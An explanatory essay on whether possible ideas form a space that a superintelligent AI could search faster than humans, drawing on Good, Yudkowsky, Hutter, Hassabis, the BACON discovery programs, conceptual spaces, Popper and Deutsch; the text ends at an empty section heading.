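# Whether there is a space of possible ideas that a superintelligent AI could search faster than humans

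## The claim that discovery is a search through possible ideas

Many arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) treat discovery as a search. On this view, the theorems, drugs, machine designs and scientific theories that nobody has thought of yet already form a space of possibilities, an *idea space*, which researchers search until they find something good. A faster searcher would then discover things sooner. In these arguments, the faster searcher is usually a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

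Forecasts of very fast progress often rely on this view. Many of them predict an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought describes what might follow: medicine that greatly lengthens healthy life and material abundance for everyone, but also new bioweapons and the risk that AI systems, or the people who control them, take over. All of this would require many new ideas. Anyone who expects it within a few years of the first superintelligence has to assume that a machine could come up with those ideas quickly, and the view that discovery is a search gives them a reason to think so.

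### The parts of a search

A thief guessing the combination of a strongbox is doing a *search*, which means producing candidates and testing them until one meets a stated goal. The lock has four dials, each marked 0 to 9, so it has 10,000 possible settings, and one of them opens the lid. The *generator* is the part of a search that proposes candidates. A very simple generator starts at 0000 and counts upward. The *test* is the part that shows how good a candidate is, in this case a tug on the lid. If the thief tries every setting in turn, with no guide to which are likelier to work, that is an *exhaustive search*. At two seconds a try, it takes about five and a half hours at worst and half as long on average.

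A thief can do much better if the space has *structure*, meaning regularities that make one test informative about untested candidates. If a badly made lock clicks when each dial reaches its correct digit, the thief can settle the dials one at a time, in at most forty tries. The search also depends on *representation*, the choice of variables, categories or language used to describe a problem and its candidate answers. If the owner used a birthday as the code, a thief who thinks in days and months has 366 candidates to try, instead of all 10,000 four-digit numbers.

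Trying possibilities faster does not always help. A thief might try to open a box by testing every setting of its four-digit lock. If the lock jams for a minute after each wrong setting, testing them all can take almost a week, however quickly the thief turns the dials. The search will fail if the box actually opens with a hidden key, and it will be useless if the box is empty.

### The argument in five premises

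The case for very fast progress carries this picture over from the strongbox to discovery in general. It has five premises:

1. Possible ideas form a definite set.
2. Discovery consists in searching that set.
3. A searcher can test candidates without long waits.
4. A machine can generate and test candidates faster than people can, or do it better.
5. Enough valuable ideas remain undiscovered.

If all five premises hold, a superintelligence should make progress very fast. The list is a reconstruction, since writers tend to state some of the premises and take the others for granted. Each premise rules out a way for a fast searcher to fail. The hidden key stands for a failure of premise 1 or 2, where there is no definite set or the answer comes from outside it. The jamming lock stands for a failure of premise 3, and the empty box for a failure of premise 5. The "or" in premise 4 is important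 because having the same thoughts sooner is different from having better thoughts.

### How proponents state it

The best-known version of the claim is also the oldest, and it does not mention search. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, so that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Quotations often omit the end of that sentence, which Vinge (1993) includes in *Technological Singularity*. There Good adds the condition that the machine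 be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Good's reasoning depends on premise 4 for one kind of discovery, the design of machines. It also depends on premise 5, since a better design has to be available at each round. The word "explosion" suggests that the rounds are short, which brings in premise 3, although the passage gives no timescale. The reasoning does not depend on premises 1 and 2. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A reader can accept the whole passage and still deny that those principles belonged to a set that existed beforehand. Good also did not think that speed was all that mattered. In lines from the paper reproduced on the website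 organism.earth, in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he gives computers a likely million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but gives humans the advantage in imagination.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, explicitly describes intelligence in terms of search. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization means steering the future toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as the chess computer Deep Blue steered the board toward positions it had labelled as wins. Humans optimize across domains, whereas bees build only hives and beavers build only dams; a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Human engineering is also more efficient than natural selection, which produces intricate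 designs but takes far longer. On this definition, greater intelligence means hitting a narrower target in a search space, with less computation and in more kinds of problem.

An earlier essay gives the target a size. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposes counting all the possible outcomes, N, and then counting those at least as good as the outcome the searcher reached, n. The optimization power, in bits, is

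log₂(N / n).

Opening the strongbox counts as log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. Twenty bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangements of those atoms would make a vehicle of any kind, so even an ordinary car is a tiny target.

The formula makes premise 1 explicit. Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that the calculation requires a preference ordering and a measure of the space of outcomes, which is a rule for how much of the space each region takes up. If the list of outcomes is finite, they can be counted. A reader of his essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked how anyone would choose the measure in the real world, where solutions do not come as separate items. A commenter on *Optimization* named Roko objected that a car maker already has the concepts needed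 to describe a good car, whereas an AI that transforms the world would be changing its concepts as it went along. Yudkowsky replied that the goals can stay fixed while the searcher finds new ways to reach them, much as people now light their homes with geothermal energy, a source candle makers never suspected.

"Efficient" was harder to define. Another commenter pointed out that if resources do not count, the best optimizer is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. After the economist Robin Hanson objected, Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that this was "a very naive method".

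Premise 4 is nearly true by Yudkowsky's definition, at least where the superintelligence is a machine, because a more intelligent machine is defined as a better searcher. The definition doesn't cover how long tests take or how many good ideas are left. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, addresses the supply of ideas separately. It compares past progress to a search that leaps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie next to better ones but "the jumper doesn't change its legs". An AI that could rewrite itself would change its legs, but Yudkowsky treats how much each round of rewriting would gain as an open question about returns on cognitive investment. He also warns that his definition, which he devised for other purposes, may not suit reasoning about an intelligence explosion, because the narrowness of a target corresponds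 poorly to anything in the historical record.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012), a computer scientist at the Australian National University, distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. His example of the speed argument comes from a 1996 text by Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AIs of human level do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Hutter calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity, though he expects physics to rule out a literal infinity. In this example the researchers get faster but not more intelligent. The argument also requires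 factories to produce new chips as fast as the researchers design them, which is premise 3.

To show why speed and intelligence come apart, Hutter considers an agent (anything that observes and acts) dealing with an environment. There are three cases:

- Speed up both equally, and nothing changes except by an outside clock.
- Speed up only the environment, and the agent gets more information for each action but has less time to think about it.
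- Speed up only the agent, and it has more time to think but gets less information for each unit of thought. Hutter expects its decisions to improve, though perhaps only up to a limit, since there may be only so much to extract from a given amount of information.

An AI that waits for a laboratory result is in the last of these positions, and the objection that thinking alone is not enough is based on this case.

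Intelligence, unlike speed, may also have an upper limit. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), an optimal strategy exists and is easy to learn, so a faster player who already knows it can only play the same moves sooner. Hutter doubts that humans are near such a limit in the real world. Humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and he finds no good argument for placing humans near the top of the scale. The formal theory behind this discussion defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It scores an agent by its expected performance across all of them, giving simpler environments more weight. This requires a definite set of problems rather than a definite set of ideas, so Hutter needs premise 1 only in this altered form. In the five-premise argument, these points matter most for premise 4, because evidence that machines are faster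 does not by itself show that they are better.

The most prominent current statement of this claim comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) sums up the company's systems as "finding the optimal solution in an enormous combinatorial space". Each system first learns a model of the space from data or a simulation, then uses it to guide a search toward a stated objective. A typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, too many to list in the age of the universe. In a published conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis explains that AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures which shapes are plausible, so it had to search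 only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes.

Hassabis looks for three things in a problem: a massive combinatorial space, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. These are close to premises 1 to 3, but he treats them as conditions that a given problem may or may not meet, and says that a lot of problems do. The argument for very fast progress in general has to assume that they hold for discovery as a whole, or at least for enough of it. Where tests are slow, the hope is to simulate them. Hassabis would like a virtual cell on which researchers could experiment orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory. In a talk reported in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* (2025), he asked why AI could not cut drug development from ten years to months, or one day weeks. Yet in the conversation with James Manyika he says that "asking the right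 question is the hardest part of science". The kind of search he describes needs an objective, so it can begin only after someone has chosen the question.

### Three claims that people run together

The phrase "searching idea space faster" combines three claims: that the space exists, that some method can search it efficiently, and that a machine would search it faster than humanity as a whole.

A space of possible ideas can exist and still be impractical to search. The rules of Go fix every possible game, so a best strategy exists, but Hutter thinks the universe probably lacks the matter to build a player that computes it. The number of acceptable answers is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find one. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* considered the task of writing ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and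 all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can produce either one. Far more sequences would play as a pleasant song, yet writing one of those is much harder. The claim that a space can be searched efficiently therefore needs a separate argument. Hassabis makes the bold conjecture that a learning algorithm on a non-quantum computer can efficiently find and model any pattern that nature produces. If true, that would cover proteins, but it is much less clear whether it would cover proofs, institutions or new kinds of machine.

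A separate difficulty is that a machine would have to search faster than humanity as a whole, rather than one clever person. Ten thousand ordinary people, each with a copy of the strongbox and one setting to try, would finish in two seconds. Yudkowsky sketches a view, which he attributes to Hanson without Hanson's confirmation, that no single AI would matter much compared with an economy of more than seven billion people. When a reader of *Optimization* remarked that the quality of a car depends on the society around its maker, Yudkowsky agreed that even a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science". AI systems could also work in large numbers. Hutter expects a larger virtual society to produce more inventions per year, but sees no clear link between the number of minds involved in a decision and the intelligence of the result.

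Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. AlphaFold is strong evidence that a machine can search the space of protein shapes efficiently, but it is not evidence that all possible ideas form a space. A machine might also out-invent all of humanity even if no such space existed, and Good's passage is consistent with this possibility.

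## Ways to define a set of all possible ideas

Premise 1 holds that possible ideas form a definite set, so anyone who relies on it should be able to say what the members are. Searching the set also requires a way to tell which candidates are near each other, so that a near miss can serve as a clue, and a way to test candidates. Most proposed definitions provide only one or two of these three things.

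### Libraries of every possible text

The simplest way to define such a set is to choose an alphabet, fix a length and include every string of that length. Jorge Luis Borges imagined the result in his 1941 story "The Library of Babel". Each book has 410 pages, with 40 lines per page and 80 characters per line, or 1,312,000 characters in all. Each character is one of 25 symbols: 22 letters, the comma, the full stop and the space. The library holds every possible book of this kind, which makes 25^1,312,000 books, or about 10^1,834,097. William Goldbloom Bloch, quoted in American Scientist, calculated that a universe packed solid with books would hold only about 10^84.

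Two newer libraries are defined in the same way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's Library of Mendel contains every possible genome. The computer scientist Husfeldt (2015), in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"), imagined a library of every possible piece of program code to argue that exhaustive search would never find a superintelligence in it. The mathematician Haggstrom (2015) compares both with the Library of Babel in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*. None of the three has an official measure of distance, but the obvious choice is to count the characters that differ between two entries.

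| Library | Members | Nearest neighbours | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babel | Books of 1,312,000 characters, from 25 symbols | Books that differ in one character | None |
| Mendel | DNA sequences of up to about 10 billion letters, from A, C, G and T | Sequences one mutation apart | Whether a viable organism grows from the sequence |
| Turing | Programs of up to about 10^20 characters, from 128 symbols | Programs that differ in one character | Run the program and see what it does |

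These sets are well defined, but that does little to help someone search them. Suppose the Library of Babel is in alphabetical order. A visitor needs a book's first letter to choose among 25 buildings, its second letter to choose among 25 floors, and so on. By the time they reach the shelf, they have spelled out the whole book. Haggstrom points out that anyone with a word processor already has this kind of access to the library, since they can type any book in it. Dennett calls the interesting books "Vast but Vanishing" because they far outnumber the particles in the observable universe, yet make up almost none of the library.

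The one real advantage of the Library of Turing is that every room has a computer on which visitors can run the volumes. Most programs do nothing useful and many crash the machine, but one prints a friendly greeting, and another is Eliza, a 1966 program that imitates conversation. Husfeldt grants that the library also contains a superintelligence if functionalism is true, that is, if a mind consists in what a brain does, whatever hardware does it. Some volume would then answer every question as Einstein would have. Another would do much better, because it would be smug to assume that evolution has already produced the best problem solver that logic allows. But this kind of existence is trivial, since the library contains every program.

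Texts also don't correspond one-to-one with ideas. Pythagoras's theorem appears in an enormous number of Borges's books, in many languages and with every possible misprint. A single string can also express two ideas, as "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. The distance between two texts is a poor guide to the distance between their ideas. Each of Borges's books has 31,488,000 neighbours that differ from it in one character, and in most of them the change is just a typing error. But "the drug is now safe" and "the drug is not safe" also differ in one character, while a proof and its faithful translation differ almost everywhere.

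One way to turn a set of texts into a set of ideas is to count texts with the same meaning as one idea. But meaning depends on a language and a reader, and a reader able to sort all the texts by meaning would already understand every idea in them. Programs can be compared without such a reader, because two programs can count as the same if they give the same output for every input. However, it follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. This definition also covers only ideas that are programs.

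### Problem spaces

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, defined a space by the moves a searcher can make. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) describes their *problem space* as one or more initial states and one or more operators, which turn existing states into new ones. Together, these determine a set of states. A searcher also needs a control scheme for deciding what to try next and a test for whether it has reached the goal.

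For the four-digit strongbox, the initial state might be 0000, and the operators turn one dial by one notch in either direction. The natural distance between two settings is the smallest number of turns between them, so it depends on the choice of operators. With these operators, the settings 0000 and 9999 are four turns apart, though they are as far apart as possible for a thief who counts upward.

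*Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) treats scientific discovery as the same sort of activity as solving puzzles, but admits that its goals are often less sharp. Someone solving the classic puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river knows exactly what would count as success, whereas Darwin was looking only for a way to put order into a confusing mass of facts about living things and fossils. But the paper argues that large problems break down into smaller ones, which people solve by ordinary search.

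Their main evidence was BACON, a series of programs that searched for laws in tables of numbers. In *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, Alai lists the rules that guided the first version. If a quantity had the same value in every row, the program treated it as a constant. If two quantities were linearly related in every row, it treated that relation as constant. If one quantity rose as another fell, it examined their product, and if two rose together, it examined their ratio.

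These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law of planetary motion, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to go round once. With the Earth's distance and the Earth's year as units, Mars has a distance of 1.524 and a period of 1.881. The search takes three steps:

1. D and P rise together, so the program looks at the ratio D/P. It is not constant.
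2. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them, which gives D²/P. This is not constant either.
3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two, which gives D³/P². This is constant, to within about 0.2%.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
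| Jupiter | 5.199 | 11.86 | 0.438 | 2.279 | 0.999 |

For Mars, the cube of the distance D and the square of the period P are both about 3.54. In a problem space for finding Kepler's law, the states are expressions built from D and P, the operators are multiplication and division, and the test is whether an expression stays constant. Kepler took years to find the law, which is three steps from the start in this space.

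The first version of the program had an easier task than this. Heeffer notes in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that its programmers gave it three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which fit the law exactly. A later version, BACON.3, worked with realistic distances for six planets and a margin for error, but used each planet's daily motion instead of its period.

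### Who chose the variables

One objection is that the hard part was done before BACON started. Someone had already decided that a planet's distance and period mattered and that its colour, brightness and place in astrology did not, so BACON received only two columns of numbers, both of which belonged in the answer. Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary* quotes a 1992 paper on perception and analogy, which objects that Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret each of them, whereas BACON worked only with "hand-picked, pre-structured data".

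In 1595 Kepler came to believe that the planets' distances matched the five regular solids, nested inside one another. Four years later he was calculating the distances from musical proportions. The results, which Heeffer reproduces, put Mars at 1.505 and Saturn at 8.837, compared with 1.520 and 9.164 in Kepler's earlier book. They fit fairly well, even though the idea turned out to be wrong. Kepler found the third law only in 1618, after seventeen years of work on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. Nobody knows exactly how it occurred to him, but Heeffer thinks he probably started with a mathematical proportion and then checked it against the data, which is the reverse of what BACON did.

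The operators matter as much as the variables, because the programmers' choice of operators determined which formulas BACON would reach first. Heeffer shows that the three invented planets also fit a different formula, P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10, which BACON did not find because its rules for combining quantities produced another formula first. The example is a little unfair, since some quadratic will pass through almost any three points, and real data would have ruled this one out immediately, because it gives Mercury a year of negative length.

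A better example comes from optics. The sine law describes how far light bends when it passes from one material into another, using the sines of the angles, which are ratios of sides in a right-angled triangle. BACON.4 rediscovered this law after its programmers had told it to look at sines. But the table that scholars used for centuries, from Ptolemy's *Optics*, listed the angles themselves. For light passing from air into water, it pairs angles of 10, 20 and 30 degrees with 8, 15.5 and 22.5 degrees, and each further increase is half a degree smaller than the last. When Heeffer ran a curve-fitting program on this table, it found a quadratic formula that fitted every entry perfectly but was not the sine law. The data were partly at fault, since Ptolemy or a later editor had probably smoothed the numbers, but a program that treated the table as accurate would still have produced the wrong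 law.

The clearest case is STAHL, a chemistry program also written by Simon's group, which works out what substances are made of from descriptions of their reactions. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly give off, described burning charcoal as a reaction that produced phlogiston and ash. Alai reports that STAHL, given reactions described this way, inferred that charcoal consists of phlogiston and ash. The same program, with the same rules, produced the modern answers when the reactions were described in the terms of the oxygen theory.

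Simon replied in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) that scientists search many problem spaces, including spaces of problems, instruments and representations. On this view, the decision to compare distance with period also results from a search, one that BACON did not model.

The programs did have some power to change their variables. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that the program could discover that a variable was irrelevant and ignore it. BACON.6, the version that Langley and colleagues describe, received the temperature of a gas in degrees Celsius and arrived at a law that amounts to

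pressure × volume = quantity × (8.32 × temperature + 2271.4).

Dividing 2271.4 by 8.32 gives 273, the number you add to a Celsius temperature to convert it to absolute temperature. The program had in effect found a better zero for the scale, although the user had told it which forms of equation to consider. BACON.4 could even postulate a new property. Given only the names of some wires and batteries and the currents they produced, it inferred that each wire had a fixed property, which physicists call conductance, that affected the current. Alai is unimpressed, and compares this to saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

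People also find the search hard when someone else has chosen the variables. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes an experiment in which 14 people received the planetary data without being told what the numbers stood for. Four of them found Kepler's law, using rules of thumb much like BACON's, and a fifth came close. This is good evidence that BACON modelled something people do, but it does not answer the objection, because the participants were also given the right two variables.

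Simon concedes that a scientist has to choose a representation before finding the model, or at the same time. When Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw began work on a theory of human problem solving in about 1955, they had already decided that it would take the form of a computer program. Simon also recalls studying how often words recur in books. About half the different words in a book appear exactly once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times, which fits the formula 1/(i(i + 1)) for the share of words that appear i times. Simon thought that BACON could have found the formula. But to explain it, he pictured a cascade of pools, each filling from the one above as fast as it drained into the one below, and he could not say where that picture came from.

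A space of representations would also need its own states and operators, which somebody would have to choose. A problem space is therefore a good definition of the ideas a searcher can reach from a given starting point with given moves, and it includes a distance and usually a test. But each choice of states and operators gives a different space, and the theory has no way to combine them into a single space of all ideas.

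### Geometric spaces

A geometric account starts with similarity. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors describes a concept as a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness, pitch or weight. A particular shade of orange is a point, and the concept *orange* is the region around it. The distance between points x and y can be written

d(x, y) = √(Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²),

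where xᵢ and yᵢ are their positions on dimension i, and the weight wᵢ is larger for qualities that matter more in the context. Gärdenfors proposes that natural properties are convex regions, which means that anything lying between two examples of the property is an example too. If two shades both count as orange, so does every shade between them. One way to get such regions is to pick a typical example of each category and assign every point to the nearest one.

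On this account, a new idea can be an empty part of the space. For example, someone can locate a purple banana in the space without ever having seen one. Distance is also far more sensible than in the Library of Babel, because it is based on similarity between ideas rather than spelling. The weak point is again the choice of dimensions. Gärdenfors himself mentions Newton's distinction between mass and weight, which added a dimension that ordinary perception does not provide. An idea of this kind has no location in the old space. The geometry also provides no way to tell whether an idea is true or useful.

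Language models, the AI systems that produce text, use spaces whose dimensions nobody chose. Before they existed in their current form, researchers had already trained small neural networks to predict which words appear near each other. Each word became a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts ended up with similar vectors. Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

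cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that directions in such a space could carry meaning as well. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result close to "queen". (The usual procedure excludes the three starting words from the possible answers, and without that rule the nearest word is often "king".) Modern language models use much longer vectors and adjust them to the context, so the "bank" of a river and a "bank" that lends money get different ones.

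This partly answers the complaint about BACON, because training on text produces the variables and programmers no longer pick them by hand. But the members of the set are now possible internal states of one model. Many of these vectors correspond to nothing that anyone has written, and a second model would have different coordinates, although separately trained models often arrange their concepts in similar ways. The distance between vectors is also an imperfect measure of how similar two ideas are. For example, "hot" and "cold" have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, but this measures how likely a text is, and a text can be very likely even if its claims are false.

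The learned space is most useful for generating candidates that resemble good ideas without listing all the alternatives, much as AlphaFold generates plausible protein shapes. It does not have to contain every possible idea to be useful in this way.

### What it would mean for the space to exist

People who describe ideas as "waiting to be found" may be making the stronger claim of *Platonism*, the view that abstract objects, such as numbers and sets, exist outside space and time whether or not anyone thinks of them. A Platonist would say that the Library of Babel exists in this sense and that every theorem was true before anybody proved it.

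Independent discovery seems to support Platonism, but it also has more ordinary explanations. Thomas Harriot found the sine law of refraction in about 1602, Willebrord Snell in 1621 and René Descartes a few years later. Snell and Descartes had both read Kepler's 1604 book on optics, and Heeffer thinks its geometrical diagram was their main inspiration. Harriot's work came before that book, but all three could draw on a medieval tradition of studying light with geometry. And the sine law describes physical light, which bends in the same way for everyone. Platonism also faces a well-known difficulty about knowledge. Objects outside space and time cannot affect a brain or a computer, so their existence does not explain how anyone finds them.

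The philosopher Karl Popper proposed a middle position in *Objective Knowledge* (1972). He distinguished the physical world (World 1), the world of mental states (World 2), and a World 3 that contains theories, problems, arguments and works of art. People make the contents of World 3, but those contents have consequences that their makers did not intend. For example, humans invented the counting numbers and then discovered that some of them were prime. World 3 therefore always has unexplored parts, but a searcher also adds to it while exploring it, so premise 1 would hold only for the consequences of what people have already made.

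One can also treat the space of possible ideas as a manner of speaking, without claiming that ideas no one has had yet exist somewhere. A chess player who says that a winning move is "there" means that anyone who played it, and continued correctly, would win. Likewise, "there is an undiscovered cure for this disease" can mean that some substance would cure patients who took it.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the word "intelligence" in much the same way. Critics had accused people who expect an intelligence explosion of being Platonists about intelligence. Alexander replies in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, boxing and so on. These abilities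 tend to go together, so one word can cover them all. The question of whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no clear answer, but the word is still useful.

Intellectual abilities are also correlated. Alexander cites a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and compares it with 0.76 for the grip strength of a person's two hands. Even a "strength explosion" makes sense in these terms. If someone locks steroids in a box with a very tight lid, a person strong enough to open it can become even stronger. Alexander says this makes an intelligence explosion coherent but doesn't show that one will happen.

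The same defence works for much of the argument about speed. The predictions that a superintelligence will find better batteries, proofs and vaccines sooner than people would are separate, and each could come true whether or not these things belong to a single set. They could also come true if Platonism is false. Its truth would not make them more likely, because the Library of Babel would be no easier to search if it existed independently of people.

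The defence is weaker for discovery in general than for a list of predictions. "Strength" is a useful word because people who are good at lifting tend to be good at wrestling, and test scores provide similar evidence for "intelligence". To treat "searching idea space faster" as a single ability, one would need evidence that systems that find proofs quickly also tend to find drugs, machines and workable institutions quickly. SAT scores cannot show this, because they compare people on short questions with known answers.

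Anyone who claims that humanity has explored only a tiny fraction of idea space, or that good ideas are common in it, also needs to say which set of ideas they are counting. The count depends on how the ideas are represented. By Yudkowsky's formula, the strongbox's 13.3 bits fall to about 8.5 for a thief who represents possible codes as birthdays, though the box and the code are the same.

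## Whether the possibilities can be listed before they are thought of

All the definitions of idea space so far fix what its members can be before the search begins. Several philosophers and biologists think discovery cannot work in this order, because nobody could have listed a really new idea beforehand. If they are right, premise 1 is false. A faster searcher would also seem to gain nothing, since there would be nothing definite to search.

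### Popper on predicting discoveries

Karl Popper gave the shortest argument of this kind in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. But nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because anyone who predicted it in full would already have made it. Someone who wrote out the equations of general relativity in 1900, as a forecast of what physicists would believe in 1916, would have discovered the theory. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either. He also argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it gets them.

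This is convincing about prediction, but a search can succeed without predicting what it will find. The thief at the strongbox can't predict which code will open the lid but can easily list all 10,000. Popper's point about machines concerns a predictor's own results, so it doesn't rule out a fast thinker reaching a result before a slow one. If a machine found in 2030 what human scientists would otherwise have found in 2070, it would have predicted their discovery by making it first, which is the only way Popper allows a discovery to be predicted.

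The argument is a stronger objection to confident forecasts. The forecast "A machine will cure Alzheimer's disease by 2035" does not contradict itself, since it leaves out what the cure is, and Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible. But forecasters who do not know what the cure is cannot examine it to see how many steps away it is. They have to rely on how long other discoveries took, which is a poor guide if the machine differs from the people who made those discoveries.

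### Deutsch on conjecture and criticism

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computation, builds on Popper's account of where knowledge comes from. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that people create explanations by conjecture and criticism. They guess, look for faults in the guess, and guess again. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he adds that Bayesian updating, the standard method for adjusting the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in, cannot replace the guessing because it can only select among guesses that someone has already made.

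The full version of the 2012 essay, which the magazine Aeon published as "Creative Blocks", uses this account to argue that discoveries cannot be specified in advance. A programmer writing a program to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit can specify the right output for every input. A programmer who wants a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity seems to hold galaxies together, cannot do the same. If the programmer lists the acceptable explanations, none of them will be new, because the programmer had to think of them to write the list.

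A programmer can, however, specify a test instead of a list. A program could propose an explanation of dark matter, calculate how galaxies would rotate if it were true, and compare the result with measurements. Nobody would need to know in advance which candidates would pass. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical form of Bayesian updating, starts with every possible computer program as a hypothesis and gives the shorter ones more weight. Its hypotheses therefore already include any new conjecture that a program can express. But no computer can carry it out exactly, and its list of hypotheses amounts to the Library of Turing with the shortest programs first.

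Deutsch would answer that a good explanation must do more than agree with the data. Physicists already have several incompatible candidate explanations for dark matter, from unknown particles to changes in the law of gravity, and much of their work goes into deciding which observations would distinguish them. Following Popper, Deutsch says there is no criterion of truth to program in beforehand. He accepts that the quest for understanding is "a search problem, in an abstract space of ideas", but denies that the search has a fixed objective, since people invent and revise their objectives as they go. In his account, every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search to moves likely to reach one unchanging goal. A person can decide in mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or make up a different game.

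So Deutsch objects mainly to the assumption that the searcher starts with a test for success, as the thief does in knowing that the goal is an open lid. People who want a lighter battery or a proof of a particular conjecture are in much the same position, and search describes their work well. It describes less well how they decide which problem is worth their time, which Hassabis also calls the hardest part of science.

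### Whether some minds can think what others cannot

Deutsch also defends the universality thesis that humans can understand anything that can be understood. He holds that the brain is a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AI can. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that some ideas lie beyond humans just as quantum mechanics lies beyond apes. Deutsch argues that any special piece of brain needed to grasp such ideas would only be computing something, so an artificial device could do the same computation and send the signals to the rest of the brain.

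Patel points out that in one survey more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they too could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch says the obstacle in so large a group must be software, meaning what people have learned and what they want to learn. Patel then cites identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answers that researchers cannot control for everything that affects how adults treat a child. This answer is weak because it would explain away almost any correlation. But the thesis does not depend on it, since two people could be capable of all the same thoughts even if genetic differences made one of them slower to have them.

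The thesis allows minds to differ enormously in speed and memory, but not in kind. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computer program by hand. At one step every ten seconds, they would need more than 300,000 years to do what a processor running a trillion steps a second does in one second. A mind that had ordinary human thoughts a thousand times faster would get through a century of thinking in about five weeks.

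Deutsch does not expect such a gap to last, because people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that human brains are so easy to expand. Deutsch's expectation, right or wrong, is a forecast about technology and does not follow from universality. Even if people did keep up, discovery would not be slower, since faster humans would also discover things sooner. Deutsch writes in the Oxford Martin School essay that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. If human brains can differ that much while sharing the same range of possible thoughts, we can infer very little from that range about how fast a machine could make discoveries.

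### The uses of a screwdriver

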